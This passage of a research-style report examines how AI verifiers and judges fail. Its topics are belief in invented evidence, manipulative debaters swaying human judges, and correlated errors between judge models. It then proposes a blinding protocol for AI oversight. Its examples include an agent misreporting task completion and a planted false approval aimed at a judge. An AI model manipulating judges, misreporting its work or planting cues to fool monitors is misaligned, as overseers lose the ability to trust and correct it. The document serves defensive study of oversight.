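| School arithmetic | Compare answers | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Academic knowledge | Outside fact-check | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.66 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| Common misconceptions | Outside fact-check | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.70 |

The gains are small but consistent. Changing only the presentation did not work reliably, and simplifying the language lowered every model's score on school arithmetic by 0.06 to 0.08. Rewriting justifications to sound less certain helped little, because the models often failed to identify which of their answers were wrong.

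Comparing answers also did not reliably help with factual questions, and it lowered Tulu's score on common misconceptions by 0.07. A likely reason is that a model that has learned a myth will repeat it in most of its alternative answers, so comparing them reveals no disagreement.

### Models that believe invented evidence

A second model may be no more sceptical than a person. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles and invent evidence for them. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another flagged anything that conflicted with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the flagged parts. The models under test then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives the results for the subtlest claims.

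| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | After three rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-Turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-Turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

All of these models are now dated. Wan and colleagues report that belief scores rose by an average of 93%. The scale starts at 1, so this doesn't mean belief almost doubled, but GPT-5 did move from disbelieving the typical claim to leaning towards believing it. In a separate test, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to requests for advice, often from cautious to risky.

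A model that can't look anything up has some reason to believe detailed, consistent reports. It is more worrying that the first draft of the invented evidence persuaded almost no model, but rewriting made it convincing without making it true. Developers could do the same by accident if they send a verifier's rationale back for revision until a second model stops objecting.

Qwen-Turbo was also easier to persuade when it reasoned first. Wan and colleagues suggest it checked whether the evidence was coherent rather than whether it was true.

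The proposed remedy has another model describe what the evidence is meant to make the reader believe, and places that description before the evidence as a warning. With a warning from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's score on the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and warnings from GPT-5 itself lowered the score only to 3.37. These figures cover only false claims, and a warning that made readers equally suspicious of true claims would be much less useful.

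### Style can sway a human judge

In *debate*, a proposed form of oversight, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend when an opponent is looking for flaws. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people. Each person read one debate between language models about who had committed the crime in a detective story.

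In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: repeating an early claim to anchor the reader, arguing at greater length, using logical fallacies or adopting technical jargon. Although the debaters were told not to invent facts, the manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show whether any one style worked by itself.

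Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models and swayed none in the opposite direction. So the 8.6 points show that such arguments can sway people, but they don't measure how much an average manipulative argument would.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they were asked to identify it after giving their verdicts, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

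Participants were right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, each story always used the same speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether directing judges to the evidence helps.

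### Why two verifiers can fail together

Suppose two verifiers are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one verifier's error says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. The probability that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both verifiers are wrong if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra probability from shared errors. With an error rate of 10%, independent verifiers are both wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%.

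The table also shows how much to trust two verifiers that agree, assuming that the only possible verdicts are "pass" and "fail".

| Correlation | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

If the two verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier misses more than half of the first one's errors. When the second verifier agrees with the first, the chance that the verdict is wrong falls from 10% to 6%, but a user who assumes their errors are independent will think it is about 1%.

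A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for strong models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from a standard test. The models came from three companies and were recent, though newer ones have since overtaken them. The three averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With these values, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that any two are both wrong, about seven times the chance for independent judges. The study measured 7.7 times. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, whereas a vote of three independent judges would have been right about 98% of the time.

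Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since every judge that correctly answers a question the key has wrong will count as wrong. This matters more for strong judges, because they make few errors of their own.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for another innocent explanation, that some wrong answers attract almost everyone. They tested 38 models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose free-form writing was most alike in structure and 0.09 for the least alike. Differences between models therefore seem to reduce shared errors, but even very different models share some.

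Adding more judges helps less and less. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, a panel has roughly the information of this many independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all now dated. Their average correlation was 0.39, which the formula converts to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

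A verifier from another company can still make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge had the most similar errors of any two models in the study. The researchers had expected a Gemma model to share fewer errors with a Qwen model than another Qwen model would.

These studies measured whether verifiers reached the same wrong verdict, not whether they invented the same evidence. Two verifiers could invent different reasons for the same wrong verdict, and comparing their rationales would expose a problem that comparing their verdicts would miss. But two verifiers can also overlook the same invented evidence. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invented references, two models missed the same 30. The paper suggests looking such references up in a database instead.

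### When a second reader adds protection

A second reader helps protect against invented evidence when it brings evidence the first verifier did not supply, or when it makes different errors from the first verifier and someone settles their disagreements. A second reader that only finds the first verifier's rationale plausible mostly raises confidence in the verdict and does little to catch invented evidence.

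*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested the value of new evidence on medical exam questions. When eight candidate answers all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time, depending on the exam. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Most of that difference remained when the instruction was neutral, so the evidence mattered more than the request to be critical.

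Even so, most of the wrong answers stayed the same. Suppose that 18% of unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, it would change 36 wrong ones and about 33 right ones. It is therefore better to have a person review a changed answer than to adopt the new one automatically.

The same is true of disagreement between models. Hossain and colleagues' six strongest judges, which also included three Gemini models, were wrong 11% of the time on average. Small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong judges. A version of the formula for unequal error rates gives these results:

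| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong judges | 5.5% | 11% |
| One strong and one small judge | 4.8% | 35% |

The small judge catches slightly more of the first strong judge's errors than the second strong judge does, but somebody has to settle three times as many disputes, and the first strong judge will be right in most of them. If nobody has time to settle them, the second strong judge is the better choice.

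A second reader can also invent problems. Song classified 1,995 false alarms that GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash raised while reviewing work by Claude Opus 4.6. In 136 of them, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool mentioned in the work as nonexistent. This count is approximate because Song classified the alarms by keyword. The mistake resembles Gemini 3's denial that the year was 2025, because a reviewer may treat anything missing from its training as an invention.

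Developers need to test a second reader on the first verifier's own mistakes to find out whether it helps. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a reader may catch random errors very well and still miss the ones that a particular model tends to make. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides evidence for this in questions about medical images. Verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, although the prompt did not reveal which model had written them. Many of the studies in the previous section used planted errors, so their results may overstate how well a second reader catches a verifier's natural errors.

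## A protocol for AI fact-checking and AI oversight

Each remedy so far addresses only part of the problem. Hiding a misleading note doesn't show whether a quotation is real, and checking the quotation doesn't stop a verifier from deferring to the note. The protocol below combines the remedies in seven steps. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much better support than others.

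### The seven steps

1. Filter the input. The verifier receives the material, any source it has to respect, and the requirements, but no earlier scores, labels or opinions. This step has the best support, because a verifier can't follow a cue it never receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* provides evidence on what the filter should let through. The source accounted for all of the judge's improvement in finding errors, and stating the requirements removed about 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer. A model answer is riskier. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article.

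2. Record the observations and lock them. The verifier lists what it finds, and where, before it gives any verdict. Evidence that could bias its reading of the rest arrives later and gets its own entry. Trials of locking have had mixed results. Listing the facts first helped with clinical notes, but Singh's judges did worse when the final call saw only the locked record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations included the point that people had considered decisive 73% of the time in ordinary judging and 65% with the lock. The verifier should therefore keep the original material in view when it decides.

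3. Check mechanically that the observations exist. Software matches quotations, opens links and reruns commands, which catches invented items but not real ones that prove too little. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A picture has no text to match, so a fresh copy of the model could receive a small crop and the question "What is here?" That check rests on analogy alone, with the fingerprint examiner who looks at one disputed spot.

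4. Give a verdict, with the option to abstain. The evidence for this is indirect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When told only to revise, it reached 87%. A verifier without the necessary material can therefore do more harm by guessing than by staying silent. Offering the option isn't always enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 usually described a missing picture even when it could answer that there was none.

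5. Reveal the withheld context in order, and log every change. Specific doubts come before general opinions, and a new verdict must cite a new or corrected observation. The order and the log rest on analogy with forensic practice.

6. Have a blind second verifier repeat the work. It starts from the material and never sees the first verifier's record. GPT-4.1 corrected only about half as many of an older model's mistakes when it could see that model's label. A different model is preferable, though its errors may still overlap with the first one's.

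7. Seed known cases. The developer hides cases with known answers among the real ones, including genuine photographs and finished work, and counts invented reasons as well as wrong verdicts. Researchers often test AI judges on planted errors, but hiding such cases in a verifier's daily work rests on analogy with the Houston laboratory.

### A disputed news photograph

Suppose a post shows a picture of patients on trolleys in a flooded hospital corridor. It names a local hospital, gives today's date, and credits a news agency. Several replies call the picture AI-generated, and so does another chatbot.

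The hard part is establishing the picture's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it. The protocol treats the agency's name in the post differently from the entry in the agency's archive. The name is a cue, because it makes the picture look trustworthy but anyone can type it. The archive entry is probably the best evidence available.

| Stage | What the verifier receives | What goes into the record |
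|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing yet | A list of what the filter has withheld |
| Picture | The picture alone | Water up to the trolley wheels, a sign reading "Ward 6", reflections that match the ceiling lights, an unreadable badge |
| Check | The same, while a fresh copy of the model receives crops of the sign and badge | The copy also reads "Ward 6" and attributes the unreadable badge to motion blur |
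| Caption | The claimed place and date | The hospital has a Ward 6. Nothing in the picture shows the date. |
| Provenance | The agency's archive entry and a log of the searches | The agency published the picture two years ago, from a different hospital |
| Verdict | The same | A real photograph with a false caption |
| Opinions | The replies and the other chatbot's verdict | No new observation, so no change |

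The verifier gives no provisional verdict after the picture stage, because an early rating can influence the final one, as it did for GPT-4o in the criminal cases. It still records the details first, because a verifier that already had information about the other hospital might find signs of that hospital in the blur.

Separating the caption from the picture also lets the verifier answer whether the picture is real and whether the caption is true, two questions that chatbots tend to merge. Here the picture was real but the caption was false, so the people who called the picture fake and the person who posted it were both wrong. A single verdict of "real" or "fake" would have supported one of them.

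If the search finds no match, how much that counts against the picture depends on how often the search finds genuine pictures. Suppose the picture had an even chance of being genuine before the search. If the search finds 60% of genuine news photographs on the first day and never finds a match for a fake, that chance falls to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. If the picture is minutes old and the search would find only 10% of genuine ones, the chance falls to 47%. Neither figure justifies calling the picture fake, as GPT-5 did with the Reuters photograph from Gaza. The verifier should say that it can't tell yet.

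### An agent's report that a task is complete

The second case is also invented. An AI agent had to move 1,200 invoices from a spreadsheet into an accounting database, remove duplicates and email a summary to the finance team. It reports that it has done all of this, removing 14 duplicates. An earlier reviewer has left a note: "Not complete. The tax totals for March look wrong."

The judge first receives the task, the spreadsheet, the database and the mail log. The filter holds back the note and the agent's report, because a judge that reads the report first may check only what it mentions. The judge then runs a fixed list of checks. It counts 1,186 invoices, finds no repeated invoice numbers, confirms that the amounts add up to the right total and finds the email in the log. Software saves each command with its output and runs the command again. The judge passes the work.

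The agent's report comes next, and its claims match the record. The reviewer's note contains a verdict ("not complete") and a specific doubt (the March tax). The judge receives only the doubt, phrased as a question about whether the March tax totals match the spreadsheet. It runs a new query and finds three invoices without any tax, which its earlier check missed because it covered only the amounts before tax. The judge changes its verdict to a fail, and the log records which query led to the change.

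If the March totals had matched, the pipeline would keep the pass and record both the reviewer's doubt and the answer. If the note contained only the claim that an expert had found the work incomplete, the judge would have nothing to check, so the pipeline would keep the blind verdict, record the disagreement and send the case to a person. The wording experiment by Brown and colleagues supports turning the note into a question, though they did not test this as a remedy.

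### Hiding an opinion or calibrating the judge to it

Brown and colleagues disagree with hiding the note, mainly because it also corrected some mistakes. They want to "calibrate" the judge so that it credits an earlier opinion only when its own investigation confirms it. Forensic reformers would hide the note at first and reveal it later only if it is relevant.

The flip rates show when simply displaying the note pays off. With no protection, a contradicting note overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Let p be the share of such disagreements in which the blind verdict is right. Showing the note then changes the share of correct verdicts by:

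gain = 0.30(1 − p) − 0.18p

This is positive only when

p < 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.18) = 0.625

Showing the judge a note that contradicts its blind verdict therefore helps only if the blind verdict is right in fewer than 62.5% of such cases. If the judge is right 75% of the time overall and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the reviewer has to be right more than about 64% of the time for showing these notes to help.

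Besides showing the note alone, a developer could add the one-line warning against deference, which cut the two flip rates to 5% and 12%, or adopt the reviewer's verdict whenever it differs from the blind verdict. The table gives the change in correct verdicts per 100 disagreements, compared with keeping the blind verdict.

| Policy | Blind verdict right in 40% | In 55% | In 75% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
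| Show the note | +11 | +4 | −6 | −13 |
| Show the note with a warning | +5 | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Adopt the reviewer's verdict | +20 | −10 | −50 | −80 |

If the reviewer is usually right when it disagrees with the judge, adopting the reviewer's verdict works better than showing the judge the reviewer's note. If the judge is usually right, it's best to keep the verdict it reached without seeing the note. Showing the note works best when neither is right much more often than the other, because the judge changes its wrong verdicts more readily than its right ones. A developer who hides the note from the judge can still combine the two opinions afterwards, and agreement between them is more informative if the judge didn't know the reviewer's opinion.

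The 62.5% threshold comes from one older model's results in the trial of remedies. The counts in Brown and colleagues' main experiment give thresholds of 59% for GPT-OSS-120B, 63% for Claude Opus 4.7, 66% for Qwen3-235B and 75% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's threshold also varied by task, from 88% on file organisation to zero on command-line tasks, where the note never corrected a wrong verdict. Developers should therefore measure these rates on their own task.

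Seeded cases have known answers, so the developer can use them to measure how often the blind verdict is right in disagreements. If the true rate is 75%, the developer needs about 110 such disagreements to have a good chance of distinguishing it from 62.5%.

### Whether revealing the note later keeps both benefits

Sequential unmasking might keep the useful corrections without most of the harm. The judge reads the note only after finishing its main investigation, so the note can't make it stop early. The judge also can't simply defer to the reviewer, because changing its verdict requires a new or corrected observation. It can still follow up a specific doubt, as with the March tax.

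As a rough estimate, the rule might preserve corrections to about 10% of wrong verdicts, since about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation. Human readers attributed 9% of harmful flips to fabrication. If the rule blocked all the other harmful flips and the mechanical checks caught no fabrications, the note would overturn about 1.6% of correct verdicts. Showing the note would then help if the blind verdict was right in fewer than about 86% of disagreements.

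That estimate is optimistic. It combines figures from different sets of runs, and the rule might itself cause more fabrication. A judge that is inclined to agree with the reviewer, but must cite a new observation before doing so, may invent one. The mechanical check therefore has to cover everything the judge adds after the reveal.

Some experiments have tested parts of this procedure. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and then answered again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

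The 13.1% includes cases where the advice agreed with the first answer or gave no answer, and the model never changed its mind in those cases. Opposing advice must therefore have changed about 39% of its answers even when the first answer was visible, so a visible record protects a verdict less than the 13.1% might suggest. Some of those changes were sensible, since the adviser was supposedly very accurate. But the model gave opposing advice more weight than probability theory justifies, and seeing its own answer made it more confident without any new evidence. Gemma 3 12B is an old model, and it was answering from memory, so it had no evidence to record.

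How the note is presented may also matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept a conflicting answer more often when a user presents it as a follow-up than when they see both answers together. The reveal should therefore show the note and the first record side by side in a new conversation, rather than present the note as an objection to what the model just wrote.

The two closest tests of judging gave conflicting results. In Tapwal and colleagues' test, small judge models rarely changed a locked verdict after the reveal, but mostly because they had answered "tie". Liu and Gao had a model judge code before it read a tool's false report, but this did little to protect the model from the report's influence. Neither test required a new observation before the verdict could change. No published trial appears to have compared the full procedure with both showing the note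 at the start and never showing it.

### The case manager in an automatic pipeline

An automatic pipeline may process thousands of cases an hour, so ordinary software has to do most of the case manager's work. The safest design is to send the verifier only the fields on an approved list. For the invoices, the list would include the task, the spreadsheet, the database and the mail log. The software can also replace filenames with neutral codes and start a new conversation for every item.

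Free text is harder to blind, because an agent's log may contain an earlier reviewer's comment. A separate model could remove such comments, but the verifier shouldn't remove them itself. The models that Christian and Mazor tested were unreliable at this, and sometimes sent their blinded copy a case without the question, as though the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

A developer can test the filter by randomly attaching a note claiming success or failure to each case, then asking another model to guess which note each case had. Since the notes are random, the evidence can't reveal which one was attached, so if the model guesses right more than half the time over many cases, information from the notes is getting through.

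Whoever decides which fields are relevant can make mistakes too. A developer who expects agents to cheat might include every warning in the log and leave out the successful tests. The pipeline should therefore keep a list of what it withheld, so an auditor can check whether the judge needed any of it.

### Cost

Singh's measurements give a rough idea of how many tokens this would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an average of 1,279 tokens per ordinary judgment, and 4,183 when one call recorded the evidence and another decided. Two verifiers using separate calls in this way, plus one ordinary-sized call for the reveal, would write about 9,600 tokens, or seven to eight times as many as a single ordinary judgment. The material they read would add to this total, although *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source could still find 98% of the errors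 it could find with the whole source.

The time people spend settling disagreements may cost more. If two verifiers disagree on 11% of 1,000 cases, as the strong judges in the last section would, and each dispute takes a person ten minutes to settle, the work takes about 18 hours. Few fact-checking organisations can spare that much time. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), which covers 141 organisations, 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees.

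Developers don't need all seven steps for every verdict. Removing earlier scores, starting a new conversation and running a fixed list of checks take very little effort and suit routine work. The second verifier and the ordered reveal make more sense when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when an earlier opinion contradicts the blind verdict. Developers can use seeded cases to test whether the shorter version is good enough.

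### Current professional guidance

The most detailed recent guidance for AI evaluators is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias and calibration, and document every change to the method and its effect. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarising the guidance, adds that evaluators should record the model, settings and prompts, and review detailed results for errors.

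This advice is closest to the protocol's logs and known cases. The advice covers logging changes to the evaluation method, while the protocol also logs changes to individual verdicts. Comparing scores with human judgments would miss an invented reason for a correct verdict unless the people also checked the reasons.

The document mainly covers measuring what models can do. Evaluations of AI agents are outside its scope, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It therefore helps only partly with a case like the invoices. It builds on a US draft that was open for public comment until 31 March 2026 and is described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

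The International Fact-Checking Network's Code of Principles already requires fact-checkers to document and source a fact check thoroughly enough for others to replicate it. A chatbot's impression that a shadow looks wrong would be much less likely to meet that standard than a link to an agency's archive. The protocol's locked observations and search logs would help an AI system comply.

Rules written for AI are less settled. In a 2025 newsletter, the International Fact-Checking Network was still asking how its code should address AI. In its February 2026 survey, 50.4% of signatories had formal guidelines on using AI tools, up from 32% a year earlier. For example, the *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025) from Croatia's Faktograf has separate principles for editorial and administrative work.

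In the survey, 40% of organisations said they tell readers when they have made significant use of AI in a fact check, 4.6% said they don't, and 51.5% said the question didn't apply to them. But telling readers that a chatbot helped doesn't let them check the evidence it reported.

Full Fact advises people to look beyond chatbots for credible primary sources and compare them. The protocol applies the same principle by relying on the archive entry instead of the verifier's impression of the picture. Full Fact also points out that no independent body systematically checks whether these services are accurate, and it is developing its own benchmark.

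### What the protocol cannot fix

A filter can remove a reviewer's note, but not an assumption the model acquired in training. A verifier that assumes the year is 2024 may accurately record the date on a genuine 2025 article and then treat that date as a sign of forgery. The locked record would preserve the date and the mechanical check would confirm it, but neither would catch the faulty inference. A second verifier with similar training data might well reach the same verdict.

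Giving the verifier today's date and a search tool should help, though neither always worked with Gemini 3. Before showing it the material, a developer could also ask the verifier to list its assumptions about the date and the evidence that would change them. This borrows from DNA analysts who write down in advance which results would exclude a suspect, but it is untested for AI. Including genuine reports of very recent events in the material would at least show how often the problem occurs.

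Sometimes the cue is inside the evidence. An agent could write "checked and approved by the finance team" in a comment in a database that the judge has to read. The filter can't safely delete the comment, because a false approval may be the most important thing to find. The judge can treat the comment as another claim to check, but it will have read it before making its other observations.

The protocol also can't supply missing evidence. If the photographer is unknown, no archive holds the picture, and nothing in it identifies the place, all seven steps may end in "can't tell". People who need an answer within the hour may then turn to a chatbot that will guess.
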